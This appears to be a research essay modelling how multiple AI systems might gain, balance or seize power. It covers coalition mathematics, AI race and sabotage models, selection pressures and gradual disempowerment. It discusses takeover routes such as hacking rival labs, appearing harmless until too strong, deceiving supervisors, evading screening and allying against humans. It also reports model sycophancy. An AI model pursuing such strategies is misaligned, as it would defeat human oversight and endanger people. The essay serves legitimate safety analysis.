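For the leader to break away, Millidge says, the time it needs to double its abilities must be much shorter than its lead over its closest rival. Suppose every AI doubles in strength every d months and the leader started T months before the others. The leader is then always 2^(T/d) times as strong as each follower. With a lead of three months, this gives:

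| Time to double | Leader's strength, relative to one follower | Followers needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 3 |
| 1 month | 8 | 9 |
| 2 weeks | about 91 | 91 |

Millidge leans weakly against very fast doubling because training a new model commonly takes three to six months, new chips and power plants are built at a human pace, and extra training resources bring diminishing gains. This evidence comes from how people did AI research up to the start of 2026. He acknowledges that an AI would not have to wait for a training run if it could learn new skills without retraining or improve the software around it.

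The shape of growth matters as well as its speed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that exponential growth preserves the ratios of power between AIs, while faster-than-exponential growth widens them. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, an AI with a three-month lead is only 1.2 times as strong as its follower after a year. After 21 months it is twice as strong, and about ten weeks later almost five times. Two followers could have contained it at the start, but by then it would take five. If returns diminish instead, the followers catch up and a coalition can contain the leader more easily.

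A leader also has to turn its abilities into control before the others catch up. Millidge thinks the fastest way would be to hack the rival laboratories and sabotage their training runs. Winning elections or buying up all the computing power would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. So a coalition has time to respond to an AI that is gaining money or political influence, but may need to prepare for a cyberattack before one begins.

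His argument implies that defences that stop a misaligned AI from overpowering everyone else also stop an aligned AI from removing misaligned rivals.

### How often balancing fails

Millidge notes that coalitions form more easily in games than they have in history. Players can talk instantly and most care only about winning, while rulers have often relied on slow messengers and had other priorities.

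In 2007 William Wohlforth and eight other scholars published a study of eight international systems outside modern Europe in which balancing failed and one power came to dominate. The cases included the rise of Assyria, Rome's victory over the successor kingdoms of Alexander the Great, and the Qin conquest of the other Chinese states. The scholars found that one state was likely to dominate if it could govern conquered land well enough to gain strength from it, and if no new powers entered the system from outside.

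The first condition looks easy for an AI to meet. Rome gained little from conquering a province until it had pacified and taxed it, while an AI that captured a data centre could start running copies of itself there almost at once. The second condition depends on people. New AI developers keep appearing, which helps balancing, but they could stop if training a competitive model became too expensive or if the leading AI blocked newcomers.

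Even in modern Europe, the standard example of successful balancing, alliances like those against Louis XIV and Napoleon tended to form late. Joseph Parent and Sebastian Rosato found in 2015 that great powers had formed almost no firm balancing coalitions in peacetime over the previous 200 years. These powers mostly armed themselves and doubted their allies. An attack by an AI might be over before a wartime coalition could form.

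Since the end of the Cold War, other states have also done surprisingly little to balance against the United States, although in 2008 it spent more on its military than all of them combined. One explanation, from Stephen Walt, is that states balance against threats rather than strength alone, so a powerful state that seems to have limited aims provokes less resistance. If AIs judge one another the same way, an ambitious AI could avoid a coalition by appearing harmless until it was too strong to stop.

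Free-riding is another common cause of failure, because every threatened state would like the others to do the fighting. In 1939 the Soviet Union made a pact with Germany and left Britain and France to face the Germans. Once Germany had defeated France, it could turn most of its army on the Soviet Union.

More rivals make a stronger alliance possible, but they can also make it less likely to form, because free-riding can get worse as numbers grow. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma illustrates this. Suppose an alliance is one member short and any of several bystanders could complete it. A bystander that joins gives up a fifth of what it would lose if the leader won. In the equilibrium where all bystanders behave alike, each stays out just often enough that the others are indifferent between joining and waiting. With two bystanders, each stays out 20% of the time, and the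 chance that nobody joins is 4%. With ten, each stays out about 84% of the time, and the chance that nobody joins is about 17%.

Rivals may have little time to form an alliance against the strongest agent. Suppose the leader has strength 10 and its rivals have a combined strength of 12. Together they can stop it until its strength relative to theirs grows by 20%. If its relative strength doubles every two years, they have about six months to notice and agree to act, but if it doubles every month, they have about eight days.

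### Which alliances hold together

An alliance that removes the strongest agent might then turn on its own weakest member. If the weakest member expects this, it won't join. In 2008, the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out which alliances survive this problem. They had dictatorships in mind, where no court can enforce promises between members of the ruling group.

In this model, every agent has a known strength. Any group with more than half of the total strength of the agents still in power can expel the rest without any loss to itself. The agents that remain share everything, for example in proportion to their strength, and the expelled agents get nothing. No agent can make a binding promise not to expel an ally later, so each agent looks ahead to what its allies would do next.

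1. Two agents of unequal strength can't share power. The stronger one has more than half of the total and expels the other.
2. Agents with strengths 3, 4 and 5 can. Any two of them are strong enough to expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be next, so it refuses. No agent has more than half of the total of 12, so none can act alone.
3. Now add an agent with strength 10. The total is 22, so a winning group needs more than 11, and the strongest agent needs allies. But it would have more than half of the strength in any group with one or two of the others. Even beside 4 and 5, it would have 10 out of 19. Whoever helped it would be its next victim, so nobody does.
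4. The agents with strengths 3, 4 and 5 have 12 together. They expel the strongest agent and, by step 2, go on sharing power afterwards.

The three weaker agents stay together, although they neither like nor trust each other, because any smaller alliance among them would collapse. Free-riding isn't a problem, since any two of them have at most 9, less than the strongest agent's 10, so all three have to take part. But if the strongest agent had 13, it would have more than half of the total and could expel the others.

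Strength can therefore be a liability. If the agent with strength 10 had only 4.5, the agents with 3, 4 and 4.5 would form the ruling group and expel the one with 5. They prefer this group because it has the least total strength of any stable group, so each member gets a larger share. In a follow-up paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found that members of a junta may try to reduce their own power to stay in the ruling group. An AI could do this by giving up chips, as long as it couldn't easily get them back.

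The economist Gordon Tullock had argued that juntas tend to shrink until one person rules. In the follow-up, Acemoglu and colleagues find that he is right if the members are short-sighted enough. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, the weakest agent gets a quarter of the resources in every period. If it helped the agent with 4 to expel the agent with 5, it would get three sevenths for one period and then nothing. This is worthwhile only if its discount factor is below about 0.42. A long horizon therefore keeps this alliance together, whereas it made confrontation more attractive in Saklakov's model of an AI that might be shut down.

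Real AIs would not know each other's strength so precisely, and small errors can change the result. If the strongest agent believes it has 13 when it has 10, it attacks and everyone suffers the damage. Binding promises would also change the result. If the agent with strength 10 could bind itself to share power with the agent with 5, they would have a combined 15 out of 22 and could expel the others. Any technique that lets AIs trust each other's commitments also makes it safer to side with the strongest.

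### Adding humans to the model

Suppose humans have a strength of 0.5 and three AIs have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The AIs can expel the humans and stay together afterwards. Two of the AIs could instead keep the humans and expel the third AI, but the humans would be too weak to make that group stable. For example, if the AIs with strengths 4 and 5 kept the humans, the AI with 5 would have more than half of the group's total strength of 9.5 and could expel the other two members. So the AI with 4 prefers the alliance of three AIs.

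The same rules give different results for other strengths:

| Strengths of the AIs | Strength of humans | Who stays in power |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.5 | all three AIs |
| 3, 4, 5 | 2 | the AIs with 3 and 4, and humans |
| 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 0.5 | the AIs with 4.0 and 4.1, and humans |
| 24.0, 24.6, 25.2 | 0.5 | all three AIs |

In the second row, humans are strong enough to stop either of their partners from dominating. They also claim a smaller share than the strongest AI, which makes them more attractive partners. In the third row, humans are far weaker than any AI but still stay in power, because two of the AIs are so evenly matched that a little help for either one decides the contest. Human strength matters only if it exceeds the gap between two AIs, so humans have a reason to prefer AIs of nearly equal strength. But this protection is fragile. In the last row, the AIs have all grown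 sixfold, the gaps have grown with them, and humans can no longer change the outcome.

### The case for an alliance against humans

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that any balance of power among AIs would naturally exclude humans. If there were 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, Yudkowsky would expect the 20 to cooperate with each other but not with humans, because humans couldn't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so couldn't take part in agreements that depend on reading it.

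This claim depends on binding deals. Without them, in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a ruling group of nearly equal agents is stable only if it has 1, 3, 7, 15 or a later number in that series. Leaving humans aside, 15 of the 20 superintelligences would therefore expel the other five, who would then have strong reason to seek other allies, including humans.

Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, objected to Yudkowsky that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other more often than with the people they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that all the lawyers together couldn't easily exterminate everyone else. Most lawyers also have friends and family who aren't lawyers, and they depend on a state that can punish them. D'Angelo's example is therefore reassuring only if AIs care about people or still have to fear them.

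Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that the AIs wouldn't need to read each other's code to ally against humans. Powerful parties that hate each other often exploit weaker ones together, as rival oligarchs do. Ruthenis thinks this happens because the powerful can talk to each other faster and more often than to the weak, so they have more chances to adjust a deal in their own favour when the weak are not there to object.

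He imagines a tribe that two rival industrial nations want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation considers it. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its rival many times. It hints at the offer to gain an advantage in some other dispute, and the rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work. Eventually the rival learns enough to make a better offer than the tribe could, and the two nations divide the land, though neither set out to betray the tribe.

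*Cooperation with and between AGI's* also predicts that AIs will have better tools for cooperating with each other than with people. It notes that the American constitution works partly because politicians have only a limited ability to collude. It also gives the more hopeful example of cats, which get food, affection and medical care from humans even though humans can cooperate far better than cats can.

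Ruthenis's argument is strongest where AIs talk to each other all day and people see only summaries. It explains how an alliance against humans could form among AIs that already want what humans have, but it doesn't show that each of them would prefer this alliance to any other.

### Why AIs might not close ranks

AIs with different goals are rivals of one another as well as of humans. One reply to Ruthenis's essay argues that AIs partly aligned with humans would naturally unite around humanity's interests, since they would have those in common. The misaligned AIs might then form an opposing alliance, but only out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War.

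The same commenter disputes the colonial story, because European powers mostly raced and fought each other for colonies while local peoples picked sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off for it. The commenter answered that the results varied a lot. The Cherokee, for instance, did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and their choice of allies seems to have mattered. History gives some support to both views, since rivalry among stronger powers gave weaker peoples room for manoeuvre but rarely saved their independence. European states divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves, and in 1900 rival powers sent a joint army into China. Even the Cherokee lost most of their land in the 1830s.

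Humans can also make offers. An AI that joins a conspiracy risks being reported by another member, and a single informer could expose all the others. Suppose three AIs plan to seize everything and divide it equally, with a 60% chance of success and nothing for anyone if they fail. Each can expect 0.6 × 1/3, or 20% of the total, on average, so an AI that values every unit of resources equally would want a guaranteed share of at least 20% to inform. An AI that valued each extra unit less than the last would accept less. If it valued a share x at √x, 12% would be enough. An AI whose goal needs few resources might inform in return for something humans could easily provide.

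Humans can more credibly promise to reward an AI that informs on a conspiracy, because they have courts and a record of paying what they owe, while conspirators would have to trust promises made while breaking the law. But humans might be slow to offer a reward, or unwilling to offer a large one. They would also have to judge whether the informer was telling the truth. They could easily understand a record of an AI trying to copy itself to an outside server, but not a flaw hidden in a design that no human can follow.

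Some people doubt that AIs would be especially good at working together. One participant in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* expects most AIs to end up working with the humans who created them or work with them most closely, but grants that humans could lose power anyway. In reply, the researcher Wei Dai suggested that AIs which improve themselves would eventually adopt explicit goals, because those are harder for others to manipulate. Such goals would also make deals between AIs easier.

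Carlsmith noted that each copy of a model might want power for itself, even though copies seem like the most natural allies. Gatlen adds in *AI 2027 Response* that AIs may fear that their direct successors will be misaligned with them. If so, AIs built by the same company from similar data would not necessarily be loyal to each other.

Copies that do share a goal can upset a balance. Suppose the agents with strengths 3 and 4 are such copies and act as one agent with strength 7. If the only other agent is the one with strength 5, the copies have more than half of the total strength and can expel it. If the agent with strength 10 is also present, the agent with strength 5 will no longer help the copies remove it, because they could then expel the agent with strength 5 as well. All three parties therefore stay in power, including the strongest agent.

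Aligned AIs could be the most valuable allies for humans. If the AI with strength 3 protected human interests as its own, it and the humans would count as one party with strength 3.5, alongside the AIs with 4 and 5. None of the three parties could dominate and no pair would be stable, so humans would keep a share of power through their ally. But if an aligned AI had strength 10 and three misaligned AIs had 3, 4 and 5, the misaligned AIs would form a coalition against it. Alignment does not protect against balancing, so an aligned leader would need more than half of all the strength to be safe.

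In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one commenter argued that the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, although weaker misaligned ones may be tolerable. The coalition model suggests that the outcome depends on how strong the aligned AIs are together, compared with any alliance that could form against them. If one company aligned its AI, that would help little if the AI were much weaker than the rest, and companies racing each other may skip alignment work.

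An alliance that excludes humans won't necessarily attack them. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful species and groups with different goals usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Humans could wipe out bees but benefit from pollination, and they mostly swim away from jellyfish. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy humans, but also easier to avoid them or to find energy elsewhere.

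These examples show that conflict isn't inevitable, but they are little evidence of how likely it is. Most species never compete with humans for anything important, and those that did have often fared badly. Many forest animals disappeared because humans wanted the land, not because humans were hostile to them. AIs would run on electricity and chips that people also use. Yudkowsky adds that humans would remain a threat as long as they could build new superintelligences, which gives even an indifferent coalition a reason to restrain them. D'Angelo responded that stopping people from building superintelligences would be much easier than killing them all.

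The coalition model assumes that expelling a party destroys no resources, which matters most for the weakest party. If humans had strength 0.5 and three AIs had strengths 3, 4 and 5, humans would receive 4% of the resources. If removing humans destroyed more than 4%, the AIs would be better off letting them keep their share. But if the AIs became ten times stronger while humans stayed at 0.5, the human share would fall to about 0.4%, and removing humans would probably destroy less too.

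## How races and selection shape the agents that exist

Models of coalitions take the agents and their goals as given. In practice, competing companies and governments decide which AI agents exist. Their competition could produce more agents that want control. It could also lead people to hand over control without a fight.

### Racing to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success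 is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.
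3. The gain and the cost balance at s = µ/(en). (If that number is above 1, the team takes every precaution.)

With more teams, each one is less likely to win anyway, so it risks less by taking fewer precautions. The table shows the chance of a disaster when e is 1. Dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving up half the range of capabilities if µ is 2, but only a tenth of the range if µ is 10.

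| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Information about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is very unsafe. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks. A weak team hardly ever wins when there are five teams and µ is 10, which is why extra teams reduce the danger in that one case in the table.

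Later models changed some of these results. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, a state that is ahead by 0.5 might win 62% or 99% of the time, depending on how decisive small leads are. They found that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, which makes public information safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

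*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states learn over time, so the one behind can catch up. A state that is far behind gives up, but one that is fairly close and hates the leader will gamble on an unsafe version of the technology. If such a state catches up, the shared risk falls. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, to leave them worse off.

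One kind of disaster is an AI seizing control because nobody had time to check its goals. More developers would mean more agents, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect to make each seizure harder, but most of the race models imply that each agent would also be more likely to want control.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested about 340 people in pairs. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but their chance of losing everything rose with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

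Two players who always chose Safe would expect about 59 points each over nine rounds, the average game length. If both always chose Unsafe and the maximum risk was 90%, they would expect about 7 each. People still chose Unsafe often at 90%, and no less often than at 60%, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so or if they were falling behind.

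This supports the idea that pressure from a rival matters more than the size of the risk, although the analysis wasn't planned in advance. Also, as in the older race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), only a player who took risks could suffer for it, whereas an AI that escaped control would hurt everyone.

### When a disaster would hit everyone

David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, that making a shared disaster worse need not slow a race at all. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

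leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π, whatever D is. Whether deployment is worth anything at all does depend on D. With π = 0.5 and I = 10, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a disaster (D) | Leading beats following if V is above | Deploying has positive value if V is above |
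|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". For example, if V is 60 and D is 100, the leader expects −30 and the follower −50. Each player would rather lead than follow, though both would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would then get 0. In the attack condition, a worse disaster lowers the value of acting and the value of not acting (Q) equally.

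Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that holds back can expect to survive, and one that attacks can expect retaliation. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of −50. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if V were above 120, and this threshold rises with D. In Tan's AI race, the follower cannot retaliate, and it suffers from the leader's accident even if it never deploys anything.

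Tan also concludes that a smaller disaster, or warning shot, would not stop the race by itself. It might convince both players that D is larger, but D doesn't affect the choice to go first unless each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. In that case a warning shot could speed up the race, because the motive for going first grows with D. For example, if D is 100 and a player thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 50% chance, the player gains an extra 10 by going first, which covers the whole cost of deployment.

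Two remedies would change the payoffs. A regulator could require the leader to post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys an AGI without a safety certificate. To align the leader's interests with society's, the bond would have to be 2D, twice each player's loss in a global catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much. The winner could also share the prize with the follower, who would need about 45% of it in the example where D is 100. But somebody would have to enforce the sharing on a winner that is assumed to dominate everyone else.

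The cancellation is exact only if holding back guarantees that the rival will deploy something just as unsafe. If there is instead a 10% chance that the rival also holds back, leading beats waiting only if V is above 30 when D is 100, and above 120 when D is 1,000. The size of the disaster matters again, so even a small chance of mutual restraint makes a large difference when D is large.

In a 2025 RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI would exceed the first mover's gains. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, while the players in his own model are already racing. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle whether players who are racing can still stop.

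*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research. If the risk of disaster while racing is constant, both firms do better at the slower pace once that risk is above 5% a year.

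The firms don't always do what they would prefer as a group. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and either can happen in between. This is nearly the opposite of Tan's result, mainly because each firm can see the other slow down and can respond, instead of facing a single choice between leading and following. Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

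Trust between firms also affects whether they stop racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart after stopping. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium. If each firm thinks the other may be the kind that never stops, and trust is low enough, both race until disaster is certain. When trust is moderate, speeding up the news can at first do harm, because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

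Statements by AI company leaders fit this picture better than they fit Tan's. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Such statements are easy to make, and they aren't evidence that any company would slow down alone.

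### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

States could also try to stop each other by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect sabotage from its rivals. The rivals have reason to stop the project because everyone would be in danger if the state lost control of its AI, and they would be at its mercy if it kept control. They could covertly spoil its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

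Suppose that, in Tan's example, sabotage stops nine out of ten attempts by either side, and trying still lowers a side's payoff by 10. With V at 60 and D at 100, trying is worth −12 and waiting for the rival to try is worth −5, so both hold back. But D still cancels out of the comparison between trying and waiting. Sabotage raises the value of V above which trying is worthwhile from 20 to 200 because it makes the prize ten times harder to win; it doesn't make players fear a disaster more. A state that expects AGI to be worth more than 200 would still try.

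Unlike nuclear retaliation, which comes after an attack, sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so somebody must notice the rival's progress in time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that this is the weak point of the proposal, because progress in AI is hard to observe from outside. A state could miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

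Hendrycks and colleagues recommend communicating the steps of escalation clearly, being more open about data centres, and building them far from cities. These measures would make mistakes less likely and less deadly, but would not remove the incentive to hide a project or to strike early. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing. An AI agent that expects to be bombed or to have its training sabotaged also has less to lose by trying to seize control.

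Tan's model and the case for sabotage both assume that the first state to build a superintelligence could dominate the rest. Fearon, whose theory of bargaining failure assumes no such dominance, doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal. If he is right, the loser could still launch a second strike, and neither racing nor sabotage is as urgent. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further, arguing that the contest between the United States and China is not a race and isn't worth pursuing. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing may be sensible against an opponent who is certain to race, but that it also makes the opponent more likely to race.

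### Selection among agents

Competition can also change which agents exist without anyone planning it. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the general conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary in some trait, their copies or offspring must tend to inherit it, and members with the trait must leave more copies or offspring than those without it. These conditions don't require genes or any wish to survive.

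AI agents could meet all three conditions for natural selection. Developers build many versions, reuse the weights of earlier models, and train new models on the output of old ones. Companies then make more use of the agents that bring in more money.

Even a small advantage adds up over generations. Suppose 1% of agents tend to gather more resources than their tasks need, and that this helps them spread, so that their ratio to obedient agents rises by 5% each generation. The resource-gathering agents then make up about 10% of the population after 50 generations, half after 94 and 99% after 188. Reaching half takes under two years if developers replace agents every week, and 47 years if they replace them every six months.

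Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the sabotage proposal, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection would tend to make AIs selfish. By this he meant that they would promote their own spread at the expense of others, whatever they felt or intended. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and armies that compete with each other will give more work to AIs, and more freedom too, because human supervision is slow.
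2. The AIs that people use most and find hardest to replace will have the most successors.
3. Deceiving supervisors, gaining resources and making people dependent can all help an AI reach that position.
4. Evolution has also produced altruism, but mostly towards relatives and towards partners who can return a favour. AIs would resemble other AIs more than humans, and humans might soon have little to offer them.

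The selection argument does not depend on any agent working out that power is useful. Selection would also give us a reason to expect some values more than others, which avoids Thorstad's objection that shuffling an agent's values tells us little.

The argument is weaker on who does the selecting. In a 2024 reply, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued that AI development looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders made dogs gentler than wolves by choosing which animals to breed. Developers and buyers can similarly choose obedient AIs, and few companies would keep an agent they caught spending their money on its own purposes.

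In the numerical example, developers would only have to find and remove about 5% of the grasping agents in each generation to cancel their advantage. But screening also favors agents that can evade it. If one grasping agent in a hundred can hide from every test, these agents start at only 0.01% of the population and still reach half of it after about 189 generations. Good screening delays the spread of grasping agents, and developers would have to keep improving their tests to delay it further.

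In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to people. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5, 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 56% for people. Winners chose Unsafe about 20 percentage points more often than losers. A company that kept the winning models would therefore tend to keep the less careful ones.

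However, these models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model on the rules and found that it recalled them almost perfectly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Relabelling the moves also changed some choices. The results are better evidence that models vary than that any of them has a stable attitude to risk.

Users select as well. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its model GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, partly because training had given weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI didn't want this trait and withdrew the version within days. When it replaced GPT-4o altogether in August, many users who were attached to the model protested, so OpenAI brought it back for paying customers before retiring it from ChatGPT in February 2026. But OpenAI could still remove both the trait and the model, as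 Boudry and Friederich would expect.

### Losing control without a seizure

Selection acts on companies and states too. A firm that has people check every decision may grow a little more slowly than one that leaves decisions to AI, and a 5% difference compounds for firms as it does for agents. Even if every AI is obedient, the firms that survive may be the ones that consult humans least.

In a 2021 essay, AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this could lead to multipolar failure, a catastrophe caused by many AI systems together. In his main story, companies adopt AI tools for management because they're faster and cheaper than managers. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, and people gradually lose track of what they are producing. Regulators and shareholders see rising profits and don't intervene. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines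 don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

No AI in the story plans a takeover, and replacing any one company would not help, because another would fill its role. Critch concludes that one should study the whole process as well as each agent's goals.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that AIs which really served their owners would not let them die, but would warn them and help them make agreements to stop. On this view, Critch's story still depends on AIs that fail to do what people want. The story is more convincing for harms that no owner can prevent alone. An AI could accurately tell its owner that the water was running out, and that closing the factory would only leave the rest to a competitor.

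Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a broader version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people. If AI can fill all these roles, these institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. As people lose influence in one area, it also becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

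States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what this might look like, since they can often ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and kept them. People could similarly keep the vote, own shares in AI companies and tax the profits. Those rights might not last, because people may no longer be able to defend them by refusing to work or fight, as they could in the past.

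So far the evidence is mainly about the early steps, such as people losing jobs to AI, which falls far short of losing political power. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other jobs. That October, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole labour market and found no clear disruption.

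*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., January 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might distort someone's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their own judgement. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate conversations higher when this risk was greater. A developer that trained its models on such ratings could therefore select for AIs that weaken people's control over their own lives, without anyone intending it.

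A gradual loss of control would also change the attack condition. As people hand over more factories, weapons and decisions, an AI's chance of seizing the rest rises. But Q may rise too, because an agent that expects to receive more power every year has less reason to risk an attack. Competition might then leave humans with very little control even if no agent found a seizure worthwhile.

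## What trained agents do when resources are scarce

Selection can favour agents that take resources from others, but only if such agents arise. In experiments since 2017, researchers have trained populations of agents in simple games where food is limited or rivals get in each other's way. Several populations learned to remove, confine or shut out their rivals, although nobody rewarded them for it.

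In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. People choose the world, the possible moves and the rewards, and the agent finds its own strategy. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same world, so each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others learn. A path to food that was safe for the first thousand games may become dangerous once a rival has learned to guard it. In the simplest version, each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings and doesn't try to work out what they are learning.

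### Two agents and a beam

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a two-agent game called Gathering for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. The agents move around a small board and earn 1 point for each apple they pick. A picked apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that takes two hits disappears from the board for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to hit a rival is to have the apples to oneself.

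Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed away. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired while both were on the board. The agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or tags lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training, and when the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

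An example shows why both delays matter. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every 5 steps and needs 10 steps to chase and hit a rival.

| New apples per 100 steps | Steps the rival stays away | Extra apples from its absence | Apples missed while aiming | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

In the last row, each agent already picks apples as fast as it can, so it gains nothing from being alone. In the attack condition, scarcity lowers the value of sharing peacefully (Q), and a longer absence raises the value of winning (W).

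Agents that gave more weight to future rewards tagged more, probably because tagging takes time now and brings apples later. But where apples grew back very fast, even these agents didn't learn to tag. Agents with larger neural networks also tagged more, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. The larger networks cooperated more in this game, because hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In both games, extra capacity helped the agents learn the more complicated strategy, so the first game's result doesn't mean that abler agents are more aggressive in general.

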